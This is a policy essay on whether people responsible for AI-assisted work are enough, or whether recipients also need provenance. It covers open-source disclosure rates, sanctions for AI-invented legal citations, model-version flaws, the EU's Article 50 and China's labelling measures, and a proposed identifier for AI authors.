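Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often contributors comply with disclosure rules. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) provides some evidence from eight scientific Python projects whose pull request templates all include a question about AI. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 contained a disclosure. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the pull requests involved AI, but if a fifth did, fewer than one in four of those disclosed it.

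Such figures can also depend heavily on one person. In another comparison from the same work, half of one project's commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Raskin and colleagues studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop and found that 14% of authors had disclosed AI use, including 1% who did so only after a maintainer asked. The 14% isn't a compliance rate, because some projects had no disclosure rule and maintainers presumably didn't flag good work whose author had disclosed AI. Some of the flagged work may have been written by people, since maintainers mostly gave no reason for flagging it, and the reasons they did give included remarks such as "looks AI to me".

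Hora and colleagues cite a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that disclosure increased after projects adopted one. The policy itself seems to explain some of the increase, but projects that adopt one may also start to attract different contributors or ask about AI more often during review.

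## Whether a responsible person is enough

Many maintainers who accept AI code say they care about accountability, not which tools a contributor used. Applied to work in general, this argument assumes that whoever submits a work is accountable for all of it, and that this accountability is all the protection recipients need. If both assumptions are true, recipients don't need to know what made the work.

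Holding the submitter responsible for the work has strong advantages. Recipients don't need a detector, so nobody gets accused of using AI because of how they write. People who use AI carefully do better than those who use it carelessly, whereas a ban treats them alike. The submitter also knows what they asked the agent to do, so they can usually check the result with less effort than anyone else.

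The argument that a responsible person is enough doesn't work for coursework or surveys, where recipients want to measure a person's own ability or opinion. It is more plausible for code, court filings, journalism and research, where recipients mostly want the work to be right.

### Institutions that rely on responsibility

Most major academic publishers don't allow authors to list an AI system as a co-author. The usual reason, given in *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026), is that authors must stand behind their claims, correct errors and accept the consequences of misconduct. But publishers also require authors to disclose AI use, so they evidently don't think a responsible author is enough.

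Courts rely more heavily on responsibility. When a Texas lawyer blamed AI for bogus quotes in a motion, the judge replied, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025). *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, argues that lawyers' existing duties cover AI just as they cover a typist or a junior associate, so a new rule is probably unnecessary.

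A Nebraska case shows how well holding a person responsible can work. On 4 December 2026 the state's Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer couldn't explain them and said that no generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the related arguments and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, without having to decide where the citations came from.

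The court didn't need to know where the errors came from, but people measuring how often AI causes such errors might. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), a public tracker of AI failures listed the case, although nobody had established that AI was involved. A case like this is of little use in measuring AI's error rate.

### Judgements that nobody made

To "answer for" a work can mean accepting the consequences if it is wrong, or being able to explain and defend it. Anyone can accept the consequences by signing, but *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that people are increasingly unable to explain and defend the work.

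Ye uses the term "contribution dissolution" for the mixing of human and AI contributions until it is hard to tell from the finished work who made which judgement. One person may write every sentence of an article whose central angle came from a model, while another may have a model write most of the text from a plan they worked out themselves. The danger is "unowned judgment", where AI shapes an evaluation or decision that no person is prepared to take responsibility for.

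For example, one peer reviewer forms their own opinion of a paper and has a model fix the wording, while another submits a model's objections without being able to assess them. A rule based only on whether they used AI would not distinguish between the two reviewers, and neither would a rule based only on whether they signed.

Ye suggests that institutions pick out the judgements that matter most, such as a reviewer's final recommendation, and require a person to be able to explain each one and respond to challenges. Ye doesn't conclude that recipients need a full record of how a work was produced. Such a record can show that an objection came from a model, but not whether the reviewer considered it and agreed.

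Questioning someone is a better test than a signature, but the paper offers no data and doesn't explain who would do it. A conference with 53,000 reviews could hold ten-minute calls about a random 1% of them, which would take about 88 hours. Written questions would take less time, but a reviewer could pass them to the model.

Lawyers have the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that a licensed lawyer had signed but that contained no lawyer's analysis, and calls them "the work of a bot concealed by a bar number". Steptoe reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has said a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". A court can look up whether a cited case exists, but it is much harder to prove that the lawyer had no input, because a judge usually sees only the filing.

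Sometimes the person who takes responsibility had little control over the work. Ye borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on the nearest human. A judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing legal authorities invented by AI. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. That seems fair, but one of the people who formally answered for the brief had little chance to check it properly.

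### Producing work faster than anyone can check it

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that lawyers already tell courts they didn't have time to check their AI-generated citations. The researchers also had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

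Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to look up and read the relevant part of each. Checking the brief takes five hours, even if an agent wrote it in ten minutes. In one free day, the lawyer could generate dozens of briefs but check only one or two. A lawyer who signs them all can be punished for any errors but can't explain or defend most of what they filed.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and tested an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The agent found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so most of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but someone still has to read the warnings.

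When the person who files a brief doesn't check it, the checking falls to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges, even though the filer is responsible for it. A fine paid to the court doesn't give them back the time they spent. Some courts have even faulted lawyers for failing to catch fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to the ABA Journal.

### Whether sanctions reduced invented citations

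The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and for defending those citations when challenged. Many lawyers heard about the fine, but the number of similar cases still rose enormously afterward.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

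| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the November figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. But Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's data, counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

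Rodriguez (2026) concludes in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that sanctions in US federal courts have failed to deter lawyers. Individual fines there have ranged from $250 to $7,500, and lawyers save money by not checking AI's work. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee could earn $300 an hour from other work, so five hours of checking costs $1,500. If the only penalty were a $5,000 fine, skipping the check would save money on average unless the chance of a fine was above 30%.

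Lawyers also risk their reputation and sometimes their licence. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other ethical violations. Yet some lawyers keep citing invented cases even after the problem comes to light. In a New York case described in NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, the defence submitted more than half of the invented cases when it was already on notice.

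The rise doesn't show that sanctions had no effect, because lawyers were also using AI much more. In one survey of law firms' summer associates, 96% said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted briefs and courts found five times as many fakes, the rate per brief would have halved. Clio's figures suggest about one documented incident for every 41,000 US court cases since 2023, but that rate is low partly because it includes cases in which nobody used AI.

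The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, not sanctions, and doesn't think invented citations are a major problem overall.

Some of the decline may not be real, because Charlotin finds many cases late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database contained only about 712 at the end of 2025, so he added about a quarter of those older cases later. A similar delay could explain much of the decline between the first and third quarters.

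The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said the problem now often appears as false quotes or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. A brief with an unnecessary concession might cite only real cases, so checking the citations wouldn't reveal the mistake.

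Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that Congress should require the federal courts to report every AI-related sanction. Researchers could then test whether fake citations fell faster in courts with heavier penalties. For now, the record shows that holding lawyers responsible didn't prevent a large rise in invented citations, but it doesn't show how much larger the rise would have been otherwise.

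Proposed rules in California and Texas would make lawyers' responsibility more explicit. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing affirm that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. Under either rule, a judge still wouldn't know which filings an AI had written.

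### A flaw from one model version

Even if everyone who submits code takes responsibility for it, recipients may still need to know what wrote it. Suppose researchers find that one version of a coding model tends to make the same subtle mistake in password-checking code. A project has 10,000 commits, 1,500 of them written with that version, and a maintainer needs ten minutes to check each commit.

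If every affected commit has a co-author line naming the version, the maintainer can list all 1,500 with one search and check them in 250 hours. Without those lines, the maintainer has to check the whole project, which takes nearly 1,700 hours. If only 60% of the contributors left attribution on, the maintainer can check 900 commits in 150 hours and find about 60% of the flaws.

A responsible person is a poor substitute for that list. The project could ask each contributor which model they used, but some will have left, others won't remember, and their session transcripts will probably be gone. Most open-source licences also disclaim liability, so the contributor usually owes the software's users nothing. Even a contributor who could be sued would pay only after someone had exploited the flaw.

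If a scanner can recognise the mistake, though, the project can scan everything, whoever wrote it. Provenance matters most for flaws that take careful reading to find, and it will matter less as AI makes that reading easier.

The password flaw is hypothetical, but error rates do differ between versions of a model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Assuming errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fake if that version of GPT-4o wrote it, and a 74% chance if GPT-5.1 did. A judge with limited time would want to know which model wrote the brief.

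### Many submitters with one model

Responsibility is usually assigned one person at a time, so a mistake that many people are making may go unnoticed. If the same model gives 1,000 developers the same flaw, an attacker has to find it only once, whereas 1,000 different flaws would each have to be found separately. Each developer can fix their own code and apologise without having any reason to suspect that the others have the same flaw.

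Manufacturers print batch numbers on their products, so a recall doesn't depend on every shop that sold the product accepting blame. In software, the model's name and version could serve the same purpose.

### Throwaway accounts

Responsibility works best when the person has something to lose. A lawyer has a licence and a name that courts can look up. Someone who opened an account this morning can promise to answer for every line, then abandon the account if the work is bad. In the earlier model of the incentive to conceal, such a person loses almost nothing by being caught, so they nearly always benefit from concealing AI use.

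The named person may also not exist, or may not know about the work. Vidal and Monperrus describe Project Rachel, in which they and other researchers created an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, was cited by others and was invited to review for a journal. They also mention an AI-generated article published under a real researcher's name without his knowledge. In both cases, readers would have seen a name that seemed to belong to someone responsible.

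Attribution records don't solve this, because someone who abandons accounts can also delete co-author lines. Vouching, which some open-source projects have adopted, probably helps more, because the owner of a new account needs someone to vouch for them before they can use it, and would lose that by abandoning the account.

### The EU's labelling law

The EU and China have both passed laws on labelling AI content, and they treat responsibility very differently.

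Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. People or organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose AI's role. They are exempt from disclosure if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*.

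Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the argument from responsibility into law, but it requires more than a signature. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. An editor exercising control must have the authority to change or reject the text.

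Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, written by AI and carefully reviewed, or written by AI and barely read. To find out, a regulator would have to ask the publisher for its records. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), publishers that sign the voluntary code commit to having a review policy and a named person or organisation with editorial responsibility.

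Editors may not know the origin of a text either. Ye describes an interview study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation, but were often reluctant to tell colleagues for fear of seeming lazy or careless. European journalists may well have the same worry. Provenance helps the responsible editor do their job, because an editor who doesn't know that a model drafted an article won't know to look for invented sources and may review it less carefully.

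The exemption removes the visible label but not the provider's mark, so a newspaper article that an editor has approved may still contain a watermark that someone with the right detection tool could find. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), providers that sign the code must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata, because no single method is good enough.

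The law's disclosure rule doesn't cover most of the provenance laundering described so far. It doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, which would normally include a student's essay, and an essay also isn't published to inform the public. Source code is exempt from marking, so Article 50 wouldn't help a maintainer trace an agent's bug fix.

### China's labelling measures

China's labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of content and hidden labels to the metadata of the files they generate. Anyone who publishes AI content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's label, according to the translation of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in AGORA. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so.

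| | EU (Article 50) | China (2025 measures) |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Must mark output so that machines can detect it | Must add hidden labels, and visible ones in some cases |
| People who publish AI text | Must disclose it if it informs the public on a matter of public interest | Must declare it |
| Exemption for reviewed text with a responsible publisher | Yes | No |
| Ban on removing labels | None in Article 50 | Yes, if the removal is malicious |
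| Duties for platforms | None in Article 50 | Must check for labels and warn readers |

Under the Chinese rules, a newspaper editor who checks every sentence of an AI draft and accepts full legal responsibility must still declare the use of AI when publishing the article online. Readers get more information than in the EU, but they can't tell from the label that an editor checked the article.

Platforms have to add one of three warnings. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If only the user says so, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or user statement but the platform detects traces of AI, it tells readers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. A false positive would therefore put a public warning on a person's own writing, and the measures don't include a way to appeal.

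The measures also contain a large exception, which lets an AI service provide a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one. The service's user agreement must make clear that labelling is then the user's duty, and the service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Officials may then be able to trace the copy to the user, but an ordinary recipient can't. Hidden labels don't help much with text either, because they are in the file's metadata and are lost when someone pastes the words elsewhere. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

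### How the two laws are enforced

National authorities do most of the enforcement in the EU, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is too early to judge the law by its penalties, because systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026), the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate, had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its September agenda.

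The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set no penalties of their own and leave violations to regulators acting under other laws. Four bodies issued the measures, including the Ministry of Public Security. The platforms' duty to label suspected content may matter more day to day than any penalty, since it doesn't depend on an official noticing a particular post.

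Open-weight models are the weak point of both laws because their users can leave out the mark. A regulator who later finds an unmarked text has to prove that AI wrote it.

### Identifiers for agents

Vidal and Monperrus want to record both the agent and the person responsible for it. They propose AICID, a permanent identifier for AI systems that write research papers, modelled on ORCID, which gives human researchers a unique number. Each AICID would have a public record with the model's name and version, the date of creation, and the human operator's ORCID. A journal could store the identifier with the article, so a reader who found fabricated data could look up who ran the agent.

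An identifier for the agent would provide much of what a signature lacks. If one model version turned out to invent data, journals could search for every paper that used it. But an operator may keep the same identifier when a new model comes out, so journals would also need to record the model version for each paper.

The bigger problem is that the proposal only works if people register. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that journals could use the identifier to reject AI-authored papers automatically, which gives operators a strong reason not to get one. In human-mediated submission, the person can put their own name on the paper, as they do now. The proposal would work better at journals that accept AI-authored papers or judge them by the same standard as others.

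Linking agents to people also depends on knowing who the people are. Vidal and Monperrus say that ORCID may verify a person only by email, and that AI identities have obtained identifiers on existing systems. Someone with a false ORCID could register an agent under it, and the agent would be linked to a person who doesn't exist.

### The privacy objection

A public register of agents and their operators would reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. Anyone could look up how much of a researcher's work involved AI, and colleagues might trust that researcher less. A whistleblower or a dissident who used an agent to write a report could be identified through the register. Ye warns that detailed records of how people work with AI can enable surveillance and simplistic judgements about effort.

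One answer is to keep the operator's name private. The register would record who ran the agent, but readers would see only a code and the model version. The register's administrators could pass on serious complaints or, in extreme cases, reveal the name. This protects operators from curious colleagues, but not from a hacker who breaks into the register or a government that demands the list. The logs that Chinese AI services keep for unlabelled copies carry a similar risk.

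Even a code can reveal too much if a person uses it everywhere, because anyone who identifies the person behind one work can identify them behind all the others. Using a new code for each project would prevent this, but the person would have no track record to lose, and a maintainer would have little more reason to trust the code than a throwaway account.

To find code affected by a model's flaw, a maintainer needs only the model's name and version. Thousands of people use the same version, so recording it reveals very little about a contributor, and a project can ask for it even if it allows pseudonyms.
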